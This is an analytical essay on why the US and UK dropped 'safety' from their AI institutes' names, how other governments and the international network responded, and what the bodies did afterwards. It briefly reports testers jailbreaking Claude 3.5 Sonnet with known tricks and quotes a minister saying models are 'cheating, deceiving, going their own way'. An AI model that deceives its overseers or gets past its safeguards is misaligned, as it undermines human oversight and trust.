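The idea of taking "safety" out of the institute's name predated Donald Trump's return to office. On 9 September 2024 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the House of Representatives' task force on AI, introduced a bill to establish the institute in law as the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. His three co-sponsors were Ted Lieu, the task force's Democratic co-chair, and the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee.

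U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) left "safety" out of the name but kept it almost everywhere else, repeatedly giving the centre's subject as "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety". The bill called for research on risks "across several timescales" and did not mention bias, fairness or misinformation. It also forbade any government body to use information that companies shared with the centre to regulate those companies, which would have reassured people who feared that the institute might become a regulator. The bill authorised $10 million for one year, and the centre would have expired after six years.

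The committee passed the bill two days later. At its session, a speaker still described the centre's subject as "AI robustness, resilience and safety", according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic endorsed the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned on catastrophic risks, also endorsed it. Evidently some of those most worried about AI could accept a name without "safety" if the work continued.

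Obernolte took extreme risks seriously too, at least those from misuse. In February 2025 Transformer quoted him asking whether a language model could help someone design a biological weapon or hack in a way that endangered national security. He called such dangers the "highest-level existential risk" but did not mention loss of control.

The bill never became law, and Obernolte promised in February 2025 to reintroduce it, as MacKenzie noted in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. He introduced a successor on 18 June 2026 and called it the AI Security and Innovation Act. The 2024 bill's official description had referred to evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, but the new one refers simply to the "evaluation of artificial intelligence systems", according to U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). This suggests that the word "safety"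 had become less welcome in Congress, though a bill's description is only a summary. While the House Science Committee was advancing the new bill, Obernolte was also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft with provisions for the safety of frontier models, Roll Call (2026) reported.

### From the repeal of Biden's order to the job cuts

Republicans promised in their 2024 election platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI because it "imposes radical left-wing ideas on the development of this technology". They wanted AI "rooted in free speech and human flourishing" instead (The National, 2026). Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Within days he signed another order giving officials 180 days to review everything the government had done under Biden's and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of "America's global AI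 dominance".

Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) suggested that the complete repeal might have been "a political necessity", since Trump had promised it as a candidate. Most of Biden's measures had told agencies to build up their expertise in AI. The repeal left the institute in place but removed the order it had been set up to support. Lutnick announced the change before the review's deadline in late July.

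Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February. *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs* (Whitford, 2025) reports that she had helped write Biden's order as one of his economic advisers. She would have been an unlikely choice to run the institute under Trump, whatever his officials thought of AI safety. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025), she called the institute's future "bright" and its mission "vital to the future of AI innovation". The director of NIST, the institute's parent agency, had left at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent leader.

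Two days after Kelly's departure, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the administration had cancelled the trips of the institute's technical staff and none would attend the Paris summit. The administration had also cancelled plans for other officials from the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security to attend, and sent officials from the White House's science and technology office with JD Vance instead. The absence of the institute's staff is therefore weak evidence of hostility to their work, though people who later described the institute's decline often cited it.

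A more encouraging sign came the same month, when the institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. Scale is an American company that supplies training data for AI models and also tests them. The aim was to make testing available to companies of all sizes, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Transformer told its readers to be "very bullish" about the institute's future, because Michael Kratsios, a former Scale executive, was helping to write Trump's AI policy. It doubted that Scale would have signed if the company had thought Trump was about to close the institute. This was a guess about what Scale knew, but a company with friends in the new administration was clearly willing to be associated with the word "safety". Scale called the agreement "a landmark step" and hoped to set up similar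 programmes with other members of the international network of safety institutes.

Within a week the outlook seemed much worse. On 19 February Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently. Probation usually lasts a year, and the institute was so new that most of its staff were still on it. Axios described the institute as "gutted". Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, reported that NIST might lose as many as 500 of its roughly 3,400 employees.

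Defenders of the institute appealed mainly to national security and competition. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy warned that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". In another report that week, Axios (2025) linked the planned dismissals to Vance's Paris speech and the renaming of the British institute.

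The actual cuts were much smaller. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March, according to Axios's sources (Axios, 2025). Of these, 42 worked in the offices that distribute subsidies to semiconductor manufacturers, and none were technical staff. By May, Axios was reporting that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts. Even the larger number would have been poor evidence of a campaign against AI safety, because DOGE, the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, was removing probationary employees across the federal government.

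### "AI safety" and "AI fairness" disappear from a research agreement

Officials first deleted the phrase "AI safety" from the research agreement that members of the institute's consortium signed with NIST. The consortium included more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations. In early March NIST sent them a new version of the agreement, which removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Smith (2025) gives this account in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, following a report in Wired.

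Biometric Update described the change more strongly, as an instruction to remove all references to the three terms from researchers' objectives. The difference matters because a university could accept the shorter list of skills in Smith's account and still study safety. NIST removed the same words in both accounts. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that by April, Trump's directive against ideological bias had "begun to reach government scientists and their public partners".

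The new wording resembled the Republican platform, which had also promised "human flourishing", so NIST was probably carrying out the new government's policy rather than acting on its own scientific judgement. NIST also removed "AI safety" along with two terms that researchers use mainly for work on bias and the social effects of AI. Whoever chose the words seems to have thought of "safety" as part of that work, as Ted Cruz did. Someone who mainly disliked "doomers" would have had little reason to remove "AI fairness", since many fairness researchers are themselves hostile to talk of extinction.

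NIST still asked its partners to work on bias, but the earlier agreement had encouraged them to look for discrimination in what models produce, while the new one asked them to reduce "ideological" bias. Smith, who teaches responsible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that calling research on fairness ideological was "itself a political and ideological stance". She and her colleagues had tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English and found that its answers to speakers of less prestigious varieties showed poorer comprehension and were more demeaning. She argued that unfair results are often measurable faults in a product. Conservatives could reply that political slant is measurable too, which would be a reason to study both.

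The institute's conservative critics outside the government were also looking for evidence of censorship. On 7 March Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a Christian legal group, asked the Commerce Department for the institute's documents from January 2023 to the day of Trump's inauguration that contained words such as "misinformation", "disinformation" and "harmful bias". The search terms for those documents included nothing about catastrophe or effective altruism.

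### The draft name that kept "safety"

Less than three months after NIST removed "AI safety" from the research agreement, officials were preparing to put "Safety" in the institute's new name. Two sources told Axios that the change would come within days. One had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the institute kept largely the same responsibilities, including its international work.

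On 3 June Lutnick announced a different name from the one in the draft. The US Department of Commerce's press release used "safety" only to identify the old institute. No official has publicly confirmed the draft name or explained why it changed.

Lutnick's own preferences partly explain the new name. At his confirmation hearing in late January, before the Paris summit, he praised NIST's scientists and said that he wanted a "light-touch model" for AI, in which the United States would set standards and other countries would follow them, Meyer reported. On the evening of the announcement, he told guests at a dinner in Washington that the new centre would be "a standards place" where people would go voluntarily, according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). "Standards" was therefore probably his choice, or at least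 a word chosen to suit him. "Leadership" disappeared from the draft along with "Safety", which suggests that somebody reconsidered the whole name rather than just removing one embarrassing word.

But a preference for standards does not explain why the government dropped "safety", since it could have chosen the name "Center for AI Safety and Standards". A senior official may have objected to the word after reading the draft or press coverage of it. David Sacks, who despised effective altruism, was advising Trump on AI by then, but there is no evidence that he intervened.

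Lutnick himself talked about safety at the same dinner. He described the questions people would want the centre to answer: "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" He added, "we're not going to regulate it". ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes these remarks from Deadline. Lutnick seems not to have objected to a government body checking whether models were safe, as long as companies took part voluntarily.

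Some people who wanted to save the institute also disliked its name. In March, a Brookings article had called "safety institute" a "misnomer", partly because NIST's own framework treats safety as only one quality of trustworthy AI, along with others such as reliability, privacy and fairness. It also objected that "AI safety" called to mind "speculative fears of existential risk", which it regarded as a distraction from biological weapons, hacking and disinformation. Yet it urged Congress to make the institute permanent and fund it properly. The article is good evidence that the word had a bad reputation in Washington even among people who supported the work. However, it linked that reputation to predictions of catastrophe and did not mention effective altruism. There is also no sign that Lutnick had read it.

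### What the centre kept, gained and lost

The institute continued under a new name, and Washington AI Network was wrong to report that Trump was "closing" it. A week after the announcement, the acting head of NIST told an advisory committee that the centre would "continue to operate within NIST", as slides from the meeting show (Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*). The tasks in Lutnick's statement also overlapped considerably with the institute's existing work.

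| | Task | The old institute | Lutnick's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Voluntary agreements | With OpenAI and Anthropic, from August 2024 | With AI developers and evaluators |
| Kept | Tests for dangerous abilities | Biology and cyber-attacks | Biology, cyber-attacks and chemical weapons |
| Kept | Guidelines and voluntary standards | For safety, security and testing | For security |
| New | Assessing adversaries' systems | Published tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Abilities, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" |
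| New | Opposing foreign regulation | Cooperation with other countries' institutes | Resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary" rules abroad |
| New | Dominance in standards | American "leadership" in responsible AI | "Dominance" of international AI standards |
| Dropped | Authenticating AI-generated content | Standards planned from 2023 | Not mentioned |
| Dropped | Discrimination by AI models | Research partners encouraged to look for it | Not mentioned |
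| Dropped | AI that helps to develop software and AI | Tested in November and December 2024 | Not mentioned |

The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Under these agreements the institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The testers used publicly known tricks to get past Claude's safeguards and obtain answers it should have refused to give. Lutnick wanted the centre to continue this work, and made it the companies' "primary point of contact" in the government. In March, OpenAI had similarly proposed turning the institute into a single "front door" to the government, according to Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*.

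The new international role was a bigger change. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* highlighted the instruction to oppose foreign regulation and contrasted it with the institute's earlier work with allies. This task had little to do with the science of testing and was closer to trade negotiation. It also closely matched Vance's complaints in Paris about European law. "Dominance" in standards was less of a break, since officials had promised American leadership from the beginning. When the institute opened, Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, said it would "advance American leadership globally" and create a science of "AI safety and trustworthiness" (NIST (2024)).

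The omissions from Lutnick's list are harder to interpret. He did not mention watermarking, which marks content as made by AI, although Kelly had named it as one of the institute's main concerns in March 2024, according to Nextgov. He also left out discrimination, which the administration had already removed from the research agreement. Both omissions are what we would expect if the censorship explanation were correct.

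But Lutnick also left out tests of how well AI models can help to develop software and other AI systems. Of the old institute's published tests, these were the most closely connected with loss of control, since British ministers had treated AI that helps to build more powerful AI as a possible step towards it. Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list was open to other dangers, but the word "demonstrable" suited loss of control poorly, because its worst forms still lay in the future. Obernolte's 2024 bill had used the same word, but "demonstrable safety risks" were only one part of its broader research programme.

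The American statement therefore fits the explanation based on effective altruism better than the British documents do. Lutnick does not seem to have said anything comparable to Kyle's warning in Munich about loss of control. But this does not show why he omitted the subject. His advisers might have disliked its connection with the movement, or thought the risk too speculative, as Anne Bouverot did in France.

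### DeepSeek and the tests of foreign models

Lutnick asked the centre to judge what adversaries' AI systems could do, how widely people were adopting them, and whether they contained backdoors, meaning hidden ways to control a system or get data out of it. He did not name China or any Chinese company, but DeepSeek was probably the main reason such work seemed urgent.

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a report on V3, a model it claimed could match OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Brookings, DeepSeek said V3's final training run cost only $5.6 million, compared with about $100 million to train OpenAI's older GPT-4. This comparison somewhat exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage, because its figure excludes the experiments before the final run. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had unveiled four months earlier. The venture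 capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. On 27 January the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

DeepSeek gave the government two reasons to test foreign models. Officials could no longer assume that American companies were far ahead, so they needed to know how good Chinese systems were. American businesses could also download and use DeepSeek's models, and those models might be unsafe. Enkrypt AI, a security company, found that DeepSeek's R1 model was more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code or material about chemical and biological weapons. R1 also avoided sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre.

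This explains the institute's new tasks much better than its new name. The institute could have tested Chinese models under its old name, and Brookings cited R1's weaknesses as a reason to keep it. DeepSeek's success may have made it harder to defend anything that sounded like caution, since Vance and others were already saying that the United States must not slow down. But Lutnick's announcement came four months after the crash in Nvidia's shares, and at the end of that period officials were still planning to use the word "safety".

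If the institute's duties in the draft press release were "largely the same" as before, officials may have added some of the tasks about adversaries and foreign regulation late, perhaps when they changed the name. The person who described the draft to Axios may also have seen an old version or thought those tasks too minor to mention.

### "Censorship and regulations"

Lutnick came closest to explaining the change when he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He continued, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." As a description of the institute, this is false, because the institute could not regulate anyone and its national security tests were the part of its work that he kept.

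Lutnick's words make more sense as a description of the Biden administration's AI policy in general. He gave no examples, but the most plausible are two sets of rules that the administration had justified by national security. The first was the reporting requirements in Biden's order, which were based on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for the sake of national defence. Brookings noted that many people had criticised this use of the law, and Cruz had attacked the requirements as a route to "woke" standards. The second was Biden's restrictions on exports of AI chips, which the Commerce Department rescinded in May 2025. The institute had never made the reporting requirements, and Trump had already revoked them in January.

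Carvao (2025) found the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised that standards would not limit innovators, then said in the next sentence that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". The two statements are mostly consistent if he was rejecting binding rules and restrictions on speech but accepting voluntary tests for weapons and hacking. His remark at the dinner about not regulating AI supports this interpretation.

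Lutnick's statement is the strongest evidence that the association of "safety" with censorship influenced the American decision. He put censorship first among his complaints and did not mention catastrophe, "doomers" or effective altruism. However, politicians who announce a new name have good reason to exaggerate the faults of the old one, and by June 2025 Trump officials routinely invoked censorship when criticising things Biden had created. The draft name also kept "safety", which suggests that not everyone in the department equated the word with censorship.

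### How people received the change

Groups that had defended the institute in February were mostly relieved. Carson called the announcement "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He had reacted similarly when Britain renamed its institute, saying that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on". He also had a practical reason to sound pleased, since he wanted lawmakers to give the centre more money and authority. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* agreed that the centre's main role appeared to be "more or less the same".

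Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, writing from Harvard, thought Carson's side was too relaxed. They noted that the institute began from the premise that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety", and argued that a focus on security would be easier to measure but "potentially narrow". They also examined 10,068 public comments on the administration's forthcoming AI Action Plan. Almost 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development. Commenters are not a representative sample of the public, so these figures cannot show what most Americans wanted, but they make it harder to claim that the public had demanded the change.

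The omissions in Lutnick's list support the critics' worry that the centre's remit had narrowed, although the critics inferred a great deal from a name and a press release. Carson was right that the tests for weapons and hacking had survived. Axios thought the resources NIST received would be a better guide to the administration's priorities than the name, and the administration was proposing to cut the agency's budget.

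NIST's consortium of research partners kept "safety" in its name until 29 May 2026, almost a year after Lutnick's announcement. NIST then renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, The National reported, "to reflect the group's newly expanded goals", which included innovation and AI adoption. It added that the reorganisation would help carry out Trump's AI Action Plan.

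## Which governments kept the word

Most other governments with an AI testing body kept "safety" in its name after Britain and the United States dropped it, and Australia chose the word for a new institute in November 2025. Their choices help test the explanations for the change. If "safety" had become unusable everywhere, governments that founded bodies after February 2025 should have avoided it, and some older bodies should have changed their names. If the pressure came from Washington, the changes should cluster in the American government and among the allies most exposed to that pressure.

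### Nine names

Most of the founding months below come from a list by Japan's AI Safety Institute. India and China are not in the international network of institutes that the list describes.

| Government | Name in the original language | Name in English | Founded | After February 2025? | Change of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AIセーフティ・インスティテュート | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | No | None by July 2026 |
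| Singapore | English | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | No | None by July 2026 |
| European Union | 24 official languages | European AI Office | May 2024 | No | None known; never had "safety" in its name |
| Canada | English, and Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | November 2024 | No | None by July 2026 |
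| South Korea | 인공지능안전연구소 | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | No | None by early 2026 |
| India | English | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | No | None known |
| France | Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | February 2025 | Same month | None by July 2026 |
| China | 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 | China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Same month | None known |
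| Australia | English | Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | **Yes** | None by July 2026 |

These bodies differ considerably. Singapore's is a university centre that took the title in 2024. The European AI Office also enforces part of the EU's AI Act, and the Chinese association is a network of research organisations rather than a government agency. Only Australia clearly founded its body after the British renaming, so the evidence for the first prediction is a single new institute.

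### What "sécurité" means

The French name is weak evidence, because "sécurité" can mean either safety or security. On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron's office published one declaration in two languages, as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) and *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificiel* (Élysée, 2026). The French title uses one noun for both English ones. French writers can separate the two ideas, as the declaration's opening sentence does when it translates "safe, secure" as "sûre, sécurisée", but they often don't. Canada, which must name its institutions in both languages, uses "Safety" in English and "sécurité" in French for the same institute.

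INESIA's founders therefore neither kept nor dropped the word "safety", because the institute's English name depends on the translator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) translates it as "Security", the word the British institute had already adopted in its own name.

Chinese raises the same difficulty, since "anquan" can mean either safety or security. The Korean word "anjeon" means safety, and Korean has other words for security. The Japanese name is the clearest, because the institute's founders spelled out the English words "safety institute" in Japanese script, and Japan's Cabinet Office gives "Japan AI Safety Institute" as the official English name. That leaves six governments whose bodies clearly have "safety" in their names: Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, India and Australia.

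### Why Australia chose "safety" in November 2025

Australian ministers kept the word "safety" when they announced the country's AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, after Britain and the United States had both dropped it from the names of theirs. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025) explained the decision in terms of "keeping Australians safe" and did not mention either renaming. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, wanted the institute to be "the government's hub of AI safety expertise".

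They also used "safety" in its broad sense. They connected the institute with the government's restrictions on deepfake pornography and "nudify" apps, and promised that it would help ensure that AI companies "uphold legal standards around fairness and transparency". Nine months earlier, Peter Kyle had dropped bias as a subject of the British institute's work. Even if Australian ministers or voters associated "safety" with censorship, the government still included fairness in the announcement.

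The ministers' advisers described a more modest body. The internal papers in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) show a branch of the department with no statutory powers and no role in compliance or enforcement. It was to have four teams and A$29.8 million over four years. By the end of April 2026 it was also to have its own capacity to test frontier models, as the British institute does. The officials presented it as a way to reaffirm Australia's commitment to work with other countries on AI safety, citing the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts as its basis.

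The Australian government also discussed extreme risks openly. In July 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, told an event called the AI Safety Forum that powerful models "are already doing things their creators never intended: cheating, deceiving, going their own way" (Weatherall 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*). This was a warning about something close to loss of control, from a minister promoting Australia's AI Safety Institute. The institute's *About us* uses the phrase "AI safety science" for research on how to measure, understand and shape the behaviour of AI systems.

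Japan's government had less to decide because its institute already existed, but it chose to expand it under the same name. The Cabinet Office had complained that the institute had far less money and fewer staff than its British and American counterparts. On 14 July 2026 ministers adopted guidelines that called for a much stronger AI Safety Institute, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*. Their main worry was cyber-attacks using models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Kyle would have called this "security" work, but the Japanese government evidently saw no need to rename the institute to do it.

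### The international network changes its name

The most important counterexample is the international network of AI institutes, which dropped the word. Its members met in San Diego in early December 2025, and on 9 December the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) announced that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the network's coordinator. AISI Japan dates the change to February 2026, when the network published its first list of agreed practices. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) had reported the new name the day before the UK announcement, based on a draft document that attributed the change to a "re-focus".

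British officials gave much the same reason. They wrote that the new name reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and would help the science of measurement keep up with the technology. They did not say who had proposed the name. Australian officials were still using the old name in a paper of 24 November that mentioned the San Diego meeting, so the decision may have come late or reached some members late.

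Some evidence suggests that the Americans were behind the network's new name. They had founded the network and served as its first chair, they hosted the San Diego meeting, and six months before it they had dropped "safety" from the name of their own institute. Measurement is also NIST's traditional work. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the American centre takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also says that the centre founded the network in November 2024, although the centre was then still called the AI Safety Institute. The network may have needed a neutral title to keep the Trump administration, which is still a member.

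But the members could also have agreed to change the network's name without any pressure from Washington that winter. By December 2025 only five of the ten had a body called an AI safety institute in English: Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The old name had become inaccurate for the other half, largely because Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes. France and the European Union had never used the title, and Kenya took part without an institute of its own.

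The network's work changed along with its name. Its founders hoped to encourage a common "approach to AI safety globally", according to International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement*. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists their three initial priorities as the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models and risk assessments for advanced systems. The practices that members agreed after San Diego are about method. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should set clear objectives, make their results reproducible, state their uncertainty and test in several languages. Neither these practices nor Howard Lutnick's statement about the American centre mentions synthetic content.

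Members even left open whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the quality being measured could lead to harm. Some pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk. Many public benchmarks do not, but the question would have been odd for a network with "safety" in its name. Better measurement still helps people who worry about extreme risks, and in July 2026 members meeting in Seoul decided to give particular attention to AI agents.

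### From New Delhi back to Paris

The summits had dropped "safety" from their titles by May 2024, and India did not restore it when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The programme was built around "People, Planet and Progress" and had seven themes, including jobs and skills, access to computing power, economic development, and "Safe and Trusted AI". Safety therefore had about the same rank as in Paris, where it belonged to one of five themes. But India had kept "safety" in the name of its own institute, so a summit's title is a poor guide to how its host regards the word. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

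The word returned in Paris, at a smaller meeting outside this series. The Paris Call of November 2026 covers most of what the Paris declaration of February 2025 left out. Its signatories promise a common framework for testing frontier models, with attention to cyber-attacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to risks from autonomous or misaligned models, "including loss of control". Developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut their models down, even during training. The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

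Few governments signed, and the published lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian page was still open to new endorsements, which may account for the difference. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the discussions but that the United States did not sign. China did not sign either.

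Macron was president at both meetings, so an election does not explain the change. He said in November that AI posed "real risks to our collective security". In early 2025 his summit envoy, Anne Bouverot, had said there was no evidence of a risk of losing control. The simplest explanation is that the French government took these risks more seriously once it thought there was evidence for them. That fits a government that had dropped the word "safety" because it doubted the risk much better than one that was embarrassed by the word. If the Dutch list is right, the British government was also willing to sign a text with "AI safety" in its title, 21 months after it removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

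### Where the changes cluster

Some governments still found the word "safety" usable. Australia chose it, Japan strengthened an institute with the word in its name, and France put it into the English title of a declaration. In the United States, NIST deleted "AI safety" from its research agreement, Lutnick renamed the American institute, and NIST renamed its consortium in May 2026. (One of the renamed consortium's six task groups still deals with bias, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.) Outside the United States, the only removals were at the British institute and in a network the Americans had founded.

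This pattern supports an American origin, but exposure to American pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Japan, South Korea and Australia depend on the United States for their defence, and Canada sends it most of its exports, yet all four kept the word. Britain was no more exposed than they were, so something about Britain must also have mattered. Its institute was the best known and worked most closely with the American one. Australia's, a small branch of a government department, was much less likely to attract an American senator's attention. Kyle also wanted American investment and continued access to American companies' models.

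South Korea is also a problem for the explanation that institutes were renamed because governments changed. Its institute opened under a conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and his liberal opponent, Lee Jae-myung, won the June 2025 election. Yet a 2026 AISI Japan document that noted the British name change still listed the Korean body as a safety institute. A new government has the chance to rename an institute, but it also needs a reason to do so.

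There are few cases, and they do not count equally. Canada and Singapore are weaker evidence than Australia, which had to choose a name, because a government that keeps an existing name may simply not have thought about it. The network's decision was not independent of the American one, since the United States was a member and the host. The comparison also concerns only the word. It cannot show whether the stigma came from the word's association with effective altruism or with censorship, because American officials who disliked either would have produced the same pattern.

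## What the two institutes did after the change

A government can rename an institute without changing its work, so budgets, staff and published tests are better evidence of what officials wanted to drop than the new names are. Britain kept paying for research on extreme risks. The Trump administration also kept the American institute's budget and much of its expertise, but in 2026 the White House removed one of the institute's directors and restricted what it could publish.

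### Britain went on funding the research

In the 2025 Spending Review, ministers gave the AI Security Institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was meant to promote growth, whereas Rishi Sunak had founded the institute to study AI's dangers. DSIT planned to spend £66 million on the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, though inflation will gradually reduce what that buys. Still, ministers could have cut the institute in that review if it embarrassed them, but they funded it until 2030.

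The British institute's leadership moved closer to the intelligence agencies. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, which intercepts foreign communications, became interim director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. According to the article, these connections gave the institute influence across government, although it still has no power to regulate.

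After its renaming, the British institute funded work on safety as well as security. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 per project for work on threats such as the misuse of AI and the failure of critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Critical systems can fail without an attacker, which makes such failures a safety problem in the ordinary sense. Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, talked about economic growth and jobs when she promoted the fund.

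DSIT's plan gives a single budget figure for the whole institute, so it is hard to tell how much the research on loss of control and alignment grew. Geoffrey Irving's account that this research continued is an insider's impression, but it fits the budget better than the early reports that the institute had abandoned it.

OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found in its tests, Transformer noted. On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had passed the hardest cyber-attack test it had designed, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The test, which took the institute five months to build, simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial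 research. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help.

The simulated company had no staff defending its network, and the testers used the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use either model to break into a well-defended company. The institute still called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because both models had done original security research on their own, something its staff had not seen before. A model's ability to act alone matters for loss of control as well as for crime, so a hacking test can help assess both risks.

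Work on social harms fared worse. Peter Kyle had already ruled out work on bias, and the tests that made news in 2026 were about hacking rather than discrimination. In Britain, then, the renaming marked a real change in the work on bias but very little in the work on catastrophic risks.

### The American budget stayed the same while the work grew

| | Before the renaming | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
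| Annual budget | $10 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Director | Elizabeth Kelly, until February 2025 | No permanent director from July |
| Head of AI safety | Paul Christiano | Paul Christiano, at least until the summer |
| Testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well |
| Published tests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both American | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, all Chinese |

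The American institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A government technology fund also lent it $10 million over two years, which brought the total to about $15 million. Transformer counted the loan and reported that the British institute had almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* left out the loan and put the British budget at about eight times the American one.

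An unchanged budget is poor evidence of hostility, but the centre had much more to do. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements for the centre to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The agreements also allowed tests in classified settings. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave its testers versions with weakened safeguards or none. This helps because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still contain the information needed to make one, and testers can't measure that if they see only refusals.

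Officials had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Howard Lutnick's instructions and America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. Many of the plan's recommendations name NIST, the centre's parent agency, according to the Commerce Department's *Artificial Intelligence*. Trump used the plan to assign the centre to work with leading American developers, according to NIST's list of the centre's news. The plan also called for NIST, including the centre, to lead efforts to include AI failures in emergency response standards and procedures, according to *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026). This task later brought loss of control back into the centre's work, though it seemed minor in 2025.

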